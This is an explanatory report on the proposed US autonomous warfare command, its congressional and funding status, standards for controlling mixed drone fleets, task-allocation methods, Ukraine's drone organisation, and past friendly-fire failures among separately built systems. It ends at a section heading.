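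Countries can share data without transferring authority to one another. An American drone could, for example, track a boat and pass its position to a partner's coastguard. But the partner may still need to limit how its own data is used. The United States has carried out many deadly strikes in the region on boats that it says were carrying drugs, so a government that supplied tracking data for an arrest could end up helping with a strike. In announcing the unit, Donovan did not explain how much say partners would have over the use of their data, or who would direct a patrol made up of both countries' drones.

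### What Congress had settled by December 2026

Section 917 of the Senate committee's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy, would authorise a US Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). The command would have its own budget line, component commands from the services, dedicated career fields and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review. It would also have limited authority to buy drones from online marketplaces set up for the purpose, which is less buying power than Hegseth later described for AutoWarCom.

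Section 917 would allow the command without requiring it. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a four-star general would lead it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June and sent it to the Senate five days later.

The House bill had no matching section, so the command's place in the final act depended on negotiations between the two chambers, which were still unfinished in early December. By then Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had signalled trouble for the new command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Rogers had also doubted that the final act would include major reforms to let the military repair more of its own equipment, even though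 both chambers had put repair provisions in their bills, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The command was in a weaker position than those reforms because only the Senate committee had proposed it.

Funding was just as uncertain. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Nearly all of the increase depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, House appropriators called funding major defence purchases this way "risky and uncoordinated" and included $1 billion for the group in their own bill. That would be more than four times the group's 2026 funding but less than 2 per cent of the request.

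Rogers later said that the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence had a better chance. A new headquarters could open on a small budget, but it would have much less to offer the services if it brought them no money for machines.

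### What the president can do without Congress

The president can establish a new combatant command without a new statute, as National Law Review states and contrary to what Vincent writes. Section 161 of Title 10 of the US Code gives the president this power, acting through the Secretary of Defense, and requires him to notify Congress within 60 days of using it. President Trump used it in 2019 to re-establish US Space Command, the most recent combatant command to be created.

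Trump could therefore create AutoWarCom even if the final act left out section 917. Under existing law, the Secretary of Defense could then have the services assign drone units to it. But the president could not install its commander alone, because the Senate must confirm a four-star officer in such a post.

Vincent is more accurate about the kind of command Hegseth described. Special Operations Command got its budget line and buying powers from Congress, and AutoWarCom would probably need similar legislation. West and Strasiser planned for the possibility that Congress would refuse, writing in their memo that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

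Under that fallback, the secretary can lend AutoWarCom only powers he already holds, and he or a successor can take them back. He also cannot freely move money that Congress has given to the Army or Navy for another purpose. A command built on delegation could set standards and run tests, but would have to persuade the services to spend their money as it wished. A later secretary who sided with the services could take away most of its influence without closing it.

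### Would it fight, supply forces or buy machines?

A military organisation for drones could do three different jobs. It could direct drones in operations, as Southern Command does with the forces in its region. It could train and equip drone units for other commanders, as a force provider does. Or it could buy the drones and their software. The bodies that the Pentagon and Senate have created or proposed differ in how they combine these jobs.

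| Body | Direct operations | Supply forces | Buy equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | No sign of it | Helps connect new systems to operations | Tests and integrates; the services run many programmes |
| Southern Command's unit | Yes, in its region | No; it draws on the services | No sign of it |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | No | Advises on staffing and force structure | Oversees and recommends; the services do most of the spending |
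| RASCOM, under section 917 | Apparently not | Yes, at first | Yes, within limits |
| AutoWarCom | Undecided | Probably | Wants to; a budget of its own may need a law |

Senate staff described the new command as a force provider. One staff member said at their briefing that Replicator had bought drones without a good answer to how the military would "force generate" them (turn them into trained units) and deliver those units to combatant commanders. Another said the command would later hand this work to the services. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said the command would standardise how the services use uncrewed systems in combat. That would give it influence over tactics and training but not over particular missions.

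AutoWarCom's approved mission is harder to interpret. West and Strasiser wrote that it will lead the department in autonomous warfare and work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which sounds like buying and supplying. But they also wrote that the command will "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean either attacking an enemy or giving trained units to someone else who will. National Law Review lists another body, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force might become AutoWarCom's operational arm or stay separate from it.

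Under the Pentagon's September memo, there would be little central buying, at least in the next few years. The portfolio manager's office would stay small. It would recommend how to divide investment and develop a new purchasing process, but the military departments would keep most of the money and contracts. AutoWarCom will therefore probably start mainly as a force provider with some say over purchases, much like Special Operations Command but with less money of its own. Regional commanders would continue to direct most operations.

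These plans do not settle which machines would belong to the command. AutoWarCom might be able to take over large uncrewed ships, but a small drone carried in a soldier's rucksack is nearly as much a part of an infantry squad as the squad's radio. It is also unclear whether a service's component command would answer to AutoWarCom every day or only lend it units, and who would approve a new software version for a drone that one service bought, AutoWarCom prepared and a regional commander is using.

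AutoWarCom's effect on the invented task force would depend on which job it was given. The task force's American commander has tactical control of drone A, while the US Air Force owns the drone and its mission autonomy code. If AutoWarCom only supplied forces, it would train drone A's unit and hand it over to the commander, who would give the same orders as before. If it also bought the drone's software, it might hold the code and the update channel instead of the Air Force, and the commander would have to ask AutoWarCom for changes. If it directed operations too, it might send drone A somewhere else during the mission. None of this would affect loitering munition B or uncrewed boat C, because an American reorganisation gives nobody authority over British or Australian machines.

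### The case for a separate command

Supporters think the services, left alone, will keep building drones that do not work well together. Each service has historically developed uncrewed systems for its own missions, and DefenseScoop describes the result as separate programmes and strategies with little connection between them. Wicker proposes setting common methods in one place and giving each service an office there, so that all of them adopt the latest systems. Common methods would help any commander using machines from several services. They would help more if the new command also required suppliers to make their software work together, because agreeing on tactics does not by itself make software compatible.

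A command with its own budget would protect drone programmes from the services' other priorities. Inside the Navy or Air Force, cheap drones compete for money with ships and crewed aircraft, and the officers who decide have usually spent their careers on the latter. Special forces had the same problem before their command got its own budget.

If robotics is only a temporary job, a good operator has to return to another speciality to be promoted, and the unit loses the operator's experience. Both section 917 and Project Agincourt would create permanent robotics careers. This is probably the easiest part of the plan to carry out, because the Army has already ordered an expansion of its robotics career fields and the Secretary of Defense can direct the other services to do the same without a new headquarters.

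Hegseth's main argument is speed. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said at Quantico. Marks gave the Senate the example of Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that works outside Russia's normal doctrine, buys its equipment centrally, develops tactics and trains its own operators. He said it had been devastating against Ukrainian artillery and supply hubs behind the front, and he credited its command structure as well as its drones.

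Rubicon is a useful example, but Marks relied on open-source reporting and spoke as the head of an American group with a similar purpose. He also said that Russia gave the unit significant funding. A well-funded unit with its own training would probably outperform an ordinary one under almost any chain of command. Rubicon's success shows that concentrating money and skill can work, but it is much weaker evidence that a country needs a four-star headquarters to do it.

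### The case against

Several critics object to the cost and size of another headquarters. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute noted that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star officers by 20 per cent, yet the new command would add one. In December 2025 the Pentagon had also considered reducing its combatant commands from 11 to 8. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expected the new command to duplicate staff and leadership that exist elsewhere. The portfolio manager already coordinates investment and shapes what the services buy, which strengthens her point.

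Supporters can reply that the command would be partly temporary, because Senate staff expect it to return the job of preparing drone units to the services. The staff gave no date beyond "sometime in the future". Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, doubts that such plans work. He said that even when a headquarters closes, its personnel, functions and interests tend to survive elsewhere. Congress could reduce this risk by writing an end date or a formal review into the law.

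Logan also predicted that RASCOM would act as "a sales team" for robots. The services already promote their own ships and aircraft in much the same way, so an advocate for drones could correct an imbalance, but it could also create a new one. An officer whose budget depends on drones has an incentive not to tell Congress that artillery would do a job better, so someone outside the command would have to make that comparison.

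Another objection is that drones belong with the units that use them. Most combatant commands are organized around a region or a function, but this one would be organized around a type of tool. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute expects many future robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and he would assign them to the lowest levels of each service. A platoon that needs a drone to look over the next hill cannot wait for a joint headquarters to provide one. Carr's argument is persuasive for small drones but applies less to long-range munitions or large uncrewed boats, which are too few and too expensive for every unit to have.

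David Deptula, dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, which receives money from weapons contractors, warned that centralised control could make autonomous systems less responsive to the commanders who need them most. It could also open a "seam in command and control" that an enemy would exploit. If a regional commander directed the crewed aircraft over a strait while AutoWarCom directed the drones there from the United States, each might wait for the other to attack, or both might attack the same ship, much as the Air Force and Navy interfered with each other's operations over North Vietnam.

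A command that only supplied forces would avoid most of this, because the regional commander would direct everything once the drones arrived. But control of the software could still be divided if AutoWarCom kept the update channel. The order assigning the drones could prevent that by requiring the regional commander's consent for any update, except to fix a dangerous fault.

The Air & Space Forces Association has also objected. In its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) to Wicker and the committee's senior Democrat, Jack Reed, it warned that section 917 would "greatly complicate" development despite its good intentions. The association promotes the interests of the Air Force and Space Force, which could lose programmes to the new command, but its warning is still worth taking seriously. Until someone decides which powers move to AutoWarCom, a company with a new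 drone may have to satisfy a service, the portfolio manager and the command, which could take longer than satisfying the service alone.

Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center worries that soldiers will lose the skills to fight without autonomous systems and be unprepared if an enemy disrupts them. This is a reason to keep training for such failures, whoever is in command. Some senators share the concern, and their bill would have the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects essential fighting skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

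### Ukraine has both a drone branch and drones in its brigades

In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a military branch separate from the army, navy and air force. It has its own drone brigades and regiments. Ordinary brigades have kept their own drone units too, which often fight along the same part of the front as the new branch's units.

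This arrangement suggests that a country can have both a central drone force and drones in every unit. A brigade can use its own drones against the targets in front of it, while specialists from the separate branch go where the fighting is hardest or attack farther behind the front. The branch can also develop tactics and train people for the rest of the military.

Robert Brovdi, who took command of the branch in June 2025, has said that it has about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel but accounts for about a third of the Russian targets hit. If so, its members hit far more targets per person than the rest of the armed forces, but most Ukrainian soldiers do not fly drones. Many hold trenches, drive supplies or treat the wounded, and some find the targets that drones later attack.

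The figure also comes from the branch's own commander, and the branch brought in several of Ukraine's best drone units, which were already successful. Measuring what the separate organisation adds would require comparing its crews with brigade drone crews of similar experience, using similar drones on the same part of the front. Brovdi's figure doesn't include that comparison, but it does show that Ukraine's drone units have remained highly effective in a separate branch.

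The U.S. AutoWarCom would differ from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which resemble a service with their own people and units. AutoWarCom would be a combatant command that borrows most of its people and machines from the services. It would also have to share its forces among regional commands with competing needs, whereas Ukraine is fighting one enemy along one main front. The Secretary of Defense would decide among those competing needs.

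When a brigade's drones and the separate branch's drones fly over the same area, commanders at the front also have to keep them from jamming each other's radio links or attacking the same vehicle twice. A separate command alone does not solve this problem, because the commander on the spot still needs a way to see all the drones and give each one a task.

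## How can one commander task machines from different makers?

A commander with three machines from three makers could give orders to three operators, each at the right maker's control station. With three hundred machines, this would take a hall full of operators. To task a large mixed force, the commander needs software that can assign jobs to machines, send each machine orders it can process, and collect the results.

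### From the commander's order to the machine

Suppose the commander of the invented task force wants to stop boats from laying mines in a strait, and forbids attacks within two kilometres of a fishing harbour. The order would pass through roughly these steps:

1. The staff, perhaps with software help, breaks the order into tasks, such as finding the minelayer, attacking it and keeping up a radio link. Each task has an area, a deadline, a priority and limits, including the ban around the harbour.
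2. The orchestration software writes each task in a common message format, with a field for each of these things and another for what the machine should do if it loses contact.
3. The software asks which machines are free and how long each would need, then assigns the tasks.
4. The mission autonomy on each chosen machine plans its own route and search pattern. It may find that the battery is too low, so the format also needs a message for turning a task down.
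5. The machine carries out the task. If the commander wants to approve each attack, it sends an image of the target and waits.
6. The machine reports its position, its fuel, what it found and whether it attacked.
7. The commander can change the task or recall the machine. Munition B can break off while it is circling, but probably not in the last seconds of its dive. A machine that never receives the recall follows the lost-contact instructions it took off with.

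The makers have to agree on what the fields in their messages mean as well as what they are called. One maker's drone may report a search as "complete" when it reaches the area, and another's only when it has looked at all of it. A commander who reads the two reports the same way will think the first drone has searched water that it has only reached.

Some common formats are already in wide use. NATO forces, for example, exchange positions, targets and orders over a data link called Link 16. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Boeing loaded its teaming software onto two propeller aircraft during an exercise in Florida, and that the company says the software allowed command and control between them over Link 16. Because both aircraft ran Boeing's software, the test did not show whether another company's machine would have interpreted the messages the same way.

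### NATO's standard for control stations

STANAG 4586, a NATO standardisation agreement, covers the connection between an uncrewed aircraft and the station that controls it. A station built to the standard sends the same messages to every aircraft, for example to set a route or turn a camera. A translator called a vehicle-specific module converts these messages into commands for one type of aircraft, and converts the aircraft's replies back. The aircraft's maker can supply this module without redesigning the aircraft or revealing how its autopilot works.

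Two countries may want to share an aircraft only in part, so the standard has five levels of interoperability.

| Level | What another force's station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's sensor data indirectly, through someone else's station |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Also control the aircraft in flight, but not its launch and recovery |
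| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

At level 3, for instance, an infantry unit could turn an ally's camera to look behind a building while the ally's crew kept flying the aircraft.

These levels describe technical access and do not grant the authority to use it. A British station with level 4 access to an American drone could steer it, but the station's operator would still need orders from someone with at least tactical control. A commander may also have tactical control without technical access, and the owner's operators must then fly the machine on the commander's instructions.

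The levels suit aircraft that a person flies from a station, but they are harder to apply to a machine that plans for itself. An operator who tells a drone to search an area and return by noon controls neither the camera nor the route directly, yet decides more about the mission than someone who only turns the camera. Level 5 access to forty drones would also let a commander fly any of them, but the standard would not help the commander decide which one to send. Because NATO wrote the standard for aircraft, uncrewed boat C in the invented task force would need an adapted version or a different standard.

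### The Air Force's boundary inside the aircraft

The US Air Force has also put a standard interface inside its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), semi-autonomous jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The interface connects the mission autonomy to the software that flies the aircraft. The first two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as prototypes).

The interface is part of the government-owned Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) describes A-GRA as a universal standard for mission autonomy that prevents "vendor lock", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without replacing the whole product. The Air Force wants to be able to run the best algorithms, whichever company wrote them, on any aircraft that follows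 the standard.

In an aircraft that follows A-GRA, the mission autonomy sends manoeuvre requests across the interface to the flight autonomy, which handles tasks such as take-off, landing and stable flight. Software suppliers write the mission autonomy with a common development kit, and the aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for making it work with the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

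This gives a manufacturer that also sells mission autonomy, as Anduril does, the awkward job of installing a competitor's product and getting it working well. Because the government owns the interface, it can check whether the manufacturer has followed the rules, but owning the interface does not by itself give it the code on either side.

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and separate contracts for mission autonomy, which it described as "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Reports differ on how many companies were still competing for the software work. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) counted six others, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* counted three. On 28 September Brigadier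 General Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the service was getting close to its choice, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

### What the flight tests showed

The first tests used General Atomics' older MQ-20 Avenger drone as a stand-in. In February 2025 it flew with Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, mainly to check the A-GRA interfaces. In June 2025 Hivemind scored its first simulated air-to-air kill while flying an MQ-20, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Testers also switched an MQ-20 between Hivemind and a government-owned program that used the same architecture.

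The CCA prototypes began flying in August and October 2025, according to DefenseScoop. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. A ground operator sent commands that the aircraft carried out "with high accuracy", according to a General Atomics release quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

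Later that month a YFQ-44A changed from one company's software to another's during a flight. It took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own software, Lattice, which flew the same tasks before the aircraft landed. This is the best evidence so far that one airframe can use different companies' mission autonomy. But the account comes from the two companies, and The Aviationist gives no scores comparing the two programs.

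The quick switch followed several months of close work between the two companies' engineers, including many simulations. Anduril's head of engineering, Jason Levin, called adding another company's software a "significant technical endeavor". He credited the architecture, A-GRA, with speeding up the work. That is plausible, but the time saved can't be measured without a similar project that lacked A-GRA for comparison. A coalition commander who receives an unfamiliar drone from an ally should not expect to have new software on it the next day.

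Other tests examined how a crewed fighter might direct a drone. In November 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 using a tablet. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 a single F-22 pilot gave broad tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. Shield AI said Hivemind executed the pilot's directives, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

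On 26 October Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, and they practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose how many CCAs took part or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The company expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. If it does, a tasking order that does not name the software version could be out of date within a day.

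Weapons tests have been more cautious. On 15 July a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from the investment site Primary Ignition. Lattice received the target data, and a human operator authorised the shot.

The invented task force would need machines from different makers, running different companies' mission autonomy, to share out jobs among themselves. None of these announced flights tested quite that. The aircraft that switched programs ran only one at a time, and the formation flight used Hivemind to coordinate the group. After the early tests in February, Helfrich called the programme's speed an accomplishment but added that "we've got a lot ahead of us", according to Aviation Week.

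### A nearby pilot or an operations centre?

Either a pilot in a fighter or an officer in an operations centre hundreds of miles away could send a drone the same message. In CSIS's 2024 study *Cockpit or Command Center*, Benjamin Jensen and three American colonels compared these options in three fictional air campaigns against an equally capable enemy. They argue that the better choice depends on the mission, because a pilot on the scene can respond quickly to surprises, while officers in a centre can see the whole campaign and concentrate aircraft where they matter most.

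| Mission | Who should usually direct the drones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on enemy fighters and air defences | Pilot leading the mission | The threat changes quickly |
| Defence of a wide area against aircraft and missiles | Operations centre or radar aircraft | Drones must work with ships and ground-based missiles |
| Planned attacks on supply routes | Operations centre | Staff select targets carefully and combine several kinds of weapon |
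| Searches for moving ground targets | Pilot leading the mission | Nobody knows in advance where the targets will be |
| Close support of ground troops | Controller on the ground | That person is closest to the fight |

In one of the study's examples, two F-35 fighters fly with four drones each and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader has no time to ask a distant centre, so she sends the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back. To make this possible, the study proposes giving drones prepared sets of behaviour that a pilot can choose from quickly, since a pilot in combat already has too much information to deal with.

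Another example favours giving the centre priority. Enemy fighters threaten a tanker or other valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, and the centre takes drones from a group of F-35s to protect it. The F-35s continue their mission at greater risk. Their pilots might disagree with the decision, and a drone that received orders from both the centre and a pilot would need a rule for which to obey. The existing degrees of authority can provide one. If the centre's commander has operational control and the pilot only tactical control, the pilot directs the drone until the centre reassigns it.

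The study's conclusions are sensible, but they come from reasoning about invented campaigns, not from measured results. CSIS called for exercises and war games to test them. Those tests should include jamming, which could change whether a pilot or a centre should direct the drones. A radio signal from a nearby fighter is generally stronger than one from the same transmitter much farther away, so under jamming the pilot may be the only person who can still reach the drones, even on missions that a centre would otherwise direct better.

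### Dividing three jobs among three machines

Once the commander has decided who will direct the machines, someone or something has to divide up the work. The invented task force has three jobs in the strait: scouting for the minelayer, striking it, and relaying radio messages. Suppose the documents transferring authority over the machines allow the orchestration software to assign any job to any machine. Each machine's software estimates how many minutes the machine would need for each job.

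| Machine in the invented task force | Scout | Strike | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Loitering munition B | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Uncrewed boat C | 10 | 15 | 5 |

If each machine gets one job, there are six possible plans. In the best, drone A scouts, munition B strikes and boat C relays, for a total of 4 + 7 + 5 = 16 minutes. The second-best plan totals 19 minutes and the worst 32.

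Choosing the fastest machine for one job at a time can miss the best plan. A commander who filled the strike job first would pick drone A, the fastest at striking. Munition B would then have to scout, because boat C is needed for the relay, and the total would be 6 + 8 + 5 = 19 minutes. Compared with the best plan, the strike would take one minute less, but the scouting would take four minutes more.

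Mathematicians call matching machines to jobs an assignment problem. Checking every plan is easy for three machines, but ten machines and ten jobs allow 3,628,800 plans. Computers avoid checking them all by using methods such as the Hungarian method, which is guaranteed to find the plan with the best total. The calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the force takes about eight times as much calculation. A laptop can handle that for hundreds of machines, so the calculation is unlikely to delay a commander.

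Deciding what to minimise is harder. The 16 minutes are the machines' total working time, but the mission would last only 7 minutes if all the jobs ran at once. If the strike had to wait for the scouting, those two jobs alone would take 11 minutes. In this example the same plan is best by all three measures, but it often won't be. Measuring only time also ignores the fact that munition B destroys itself when it strikes, while drone A might come back and be used again. A commander who cares about that has to add a penalty for losing the munition. National limits on what each machine may do can also rule out some plans.

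The planning software also depends on estimates from three makers. Suppose drone A's software leaves out the 4 minutes the drone needs to get into position for an attack, and reports 2 minutes for the strike instead of 6. The planning software would then calculate a total of 15 minutes for the plan in which drone A strikes and munition B scouts, and choose that plan even though it really takes 19. The same error in all three of drone A's estimates would do less harm. Every plan uses drone A exactly once, so the totals would be wrong but the software would still choose the right plan. A common standard should therefore define what each estimate includes, especially time that only some jobs require.

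### When the machines lose contact with the planner

A central planner needs recent information from every machine and a working link to send each one its job. An enemy will try to jam those links. Battlefields have heavy electronic interference and limited bandwidth, so drones in a swarm need enough onboard computing power to operate semi-independently (DroneDJ, 2026).

If the machines can still communicate with one another, they can hold an auction. In a simple version, each machine bids for its fastest job, and its bid is the number of extra minutes its second-fastest job would take. With the figures above, no machines compete because each has a different fastest job. But suppose munition B drifts closer to the search area and can now scout in 6 minutes instead of 8, making scouting the fastest job for both it and drone A. Striking would take drone A 2 minutes longer than scouting, so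 it bids 2. Striking would take munition B only 1 minute longer, so it bids 1. Drone A wins the scouting job and munition B takes the strike. The total is still 16 minutes, compared with 17 if they had swapped.

A single round like this will not always find the best plan for a larger force. In 1979 the engineer Dimitri Bertsekas devised an auction with repeated rounds, in which machines can outbid one another until every machine has a job. Each new bid must exceed the last by at least a small step. The final total is worse than the best possible total by at most that step times the number of machines. With three machines and a step of six seconds, the total is at most 18 seconds worse.

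The auction can run without headquarters, but it still needs a network. If boat C drops out of contact, drone A and munition B cannot detect whether it is still relaying messages. One of them may take over a job that the boat is already doing, or both may leave the job to the boat after it has sunk. Duplicating a relay job wastes some fuel, but duplicating an attack on an enemy boat is much worse, because the second machine may arrive when the crew is already in the water. A force like this one would probably be wise to let the machines auction scouting and relay jobs among themselves but require a person's approval for any strike. It would then miss some targets while the links were jammed.

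A central planner is better while communications hold, since it can use information the machines don't have, such as plans for tomorrow's operation or a warning about a hospital ship. Headquarters could combine the two methods by sending out a plan with an expiry time and having the machines start an auction only if the plan expired before a new one arrived.

### The Pentagon's contest for orchestration software

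The Pentagon has tried to buy software for mixed forces before. In November 2024, it chose seven companies from 251 proposals as part of Replicator, according to Defense News' *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024). Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were to work on coordinating thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The other four were to work on the communications supporting them.

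The Pentagon started again on 13 January 2026 with a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software must turn voice, text or touch commands into actions by vehicles from any maker, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies face a series of increasingly difficult trials, and any that fails one is eliminated. Francis Donovan, who then ran the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

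Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload and worked with a range of machines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, but named no winner and gave no scores. It will publish results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there is no public measure yet of how many machines one operator can handle with this software, or how often it misinterprets an order.

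Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, although its submission had been among the successful ones. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). OpenAI joined two defence companies' entries, but its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, not operate the swarm or select targets, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI also entered. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling how the drones behave, according to The Decoder.

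That limit makes sense, but translation still takes judgment. If the commander of the invented task force says "stop the minelayers, but stay clear of the harbour", the software has to decide whether "stay clear" forbids flying near the harbour or only attacking there, and how far away is far enough. A mistake in the translation goes to every machine at once. The software should show the commander the translated task on a map, with its limits, and wait for confirmation before sending it. This would take a few seconds and catch many mistakes, though a tired commander may start confirming tasks without reading them.

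### Ukraine's Delta and America's several systems

Many Ukrainian units already share a software system called Delta. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. According to CSIS, developers added applications one at a time as units asked for them, including tools to keep drones out of one another's way, identify friendly forces, stream live video with AI analysis and send secure messages. Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Its developers connected it to NATO standards, Link 16 and a Polish artillery system after it was already in wide use.

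The Pentagon spent years on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons, before making Maven Smart System its backbone in March 2026. Maven, which NATO also uses, was built for intelligence and targeting. *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Mande, argues that Maven shows commanders what the enemy is doing but was not designed to plan missions, manage airspace and direct thousands of drones in real time.

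They also accuse the services of recreating the fragmentation that the joint plan was supposed to end. The Navy has Project Overmatch and the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System. The Marine Corps uses Maven through its own Project Dynamis. The Army has a Maven contract too, but in July 2025 it started another programme, Next Generation Command and Control, in which Lockheed Martin and Anduril each lead a team. Army units told CSIS that they were still struggling with ill-fitting versions of the Android map software they use near the front.

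The Army's leadership has largely accepted the criticism. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and contrasted it with America's fragmented systems. In May 2026 the Army brought large contractors to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, an effort to make their products exchange data through open interfaces. Bondar and Mande call this a step in the right direction but only a patch. The Air Force has another practical answer in A-GRA, which lets several suppliers compete using a common interface, though so far only for one family of aircraft.

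The services can reasonably keep some systems separate, because a submarine crew and an artillery battery need different information on their screens, and a fault in one shared program could stop every service at once. Separate programs do little harm if they exchange tasks and reports reliably. That exchange has failed if an Army drone finds a target and the Navy munition nearest to it never receives the message.

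Delta also offers only limited evidence for other militaries. Ukraine could build much of its system from scratch, whereas the United States has decades of older equipment to connect. Bondar and Mande do not measure how many more targets Ukrainian units hit because of Delta, and none of the functions they list automatically assigns a drone to a target. Delta mainly helps people see the same information and coordinate. That may be the better place for a coalition commander to start, because an ally can share its drone's data without letting anyone else's software direct the drone.

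## What goes wrong when separately built systems operate together?

Testing a military system before it enters service often reveals little about how it will behave alongside equipment that someone else built. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft.

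### Four failures that separate tests can miss

Two machines may classify the same object differently. Suppose drone A and boat C in the invented task force see the same vessel in the strait. They run the same company's image-recognition model, but Australia has not installed the latest version, and the boat sees the vessel from the side while the drone sees it from above. The drone reports a minelayer and the boat reports a fishing vessel. If their position reports differ slightly, the orchestration software may show two vessels instead of one, and the commander may send munition B to attack a fishing crew. Both machines could still be within the error rate their owners accepted.

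Machines can also hold different versions of the orders. If the commander widens the no-attack zone around the fishing harbour from two kilometres to three while munition B is out of contact, the munition may strike a boat 2.5 kilometres from the harbour without breaking any order it received.

The same thing can happen with the labels that systems use for objects. In July 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes one reconstruction in which the ship's Aegis combat system automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one that another American ship had entered. By the time the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This would explain why several crew members reported that the climbing airliner was descending, though they may have mistaken its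 decreasing range for its altitude.

In a third kind of failure, each system reacts to the other. In March 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it, without killing anyone. Software can keep such a loop going much longer. If a drone must stay 100 metres from other aircraft and an ally's escort drone must follow it at 50 metres, the first drone will keep moving away and the escort will keep closing in. The pair may leave the search area even though both are following their rules.

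Finally, a fault in a shared component can affect several machines. For example, a bad update to the recognition model could make all three machines in the invented task force mistake fishing gear for mines on the same day.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado

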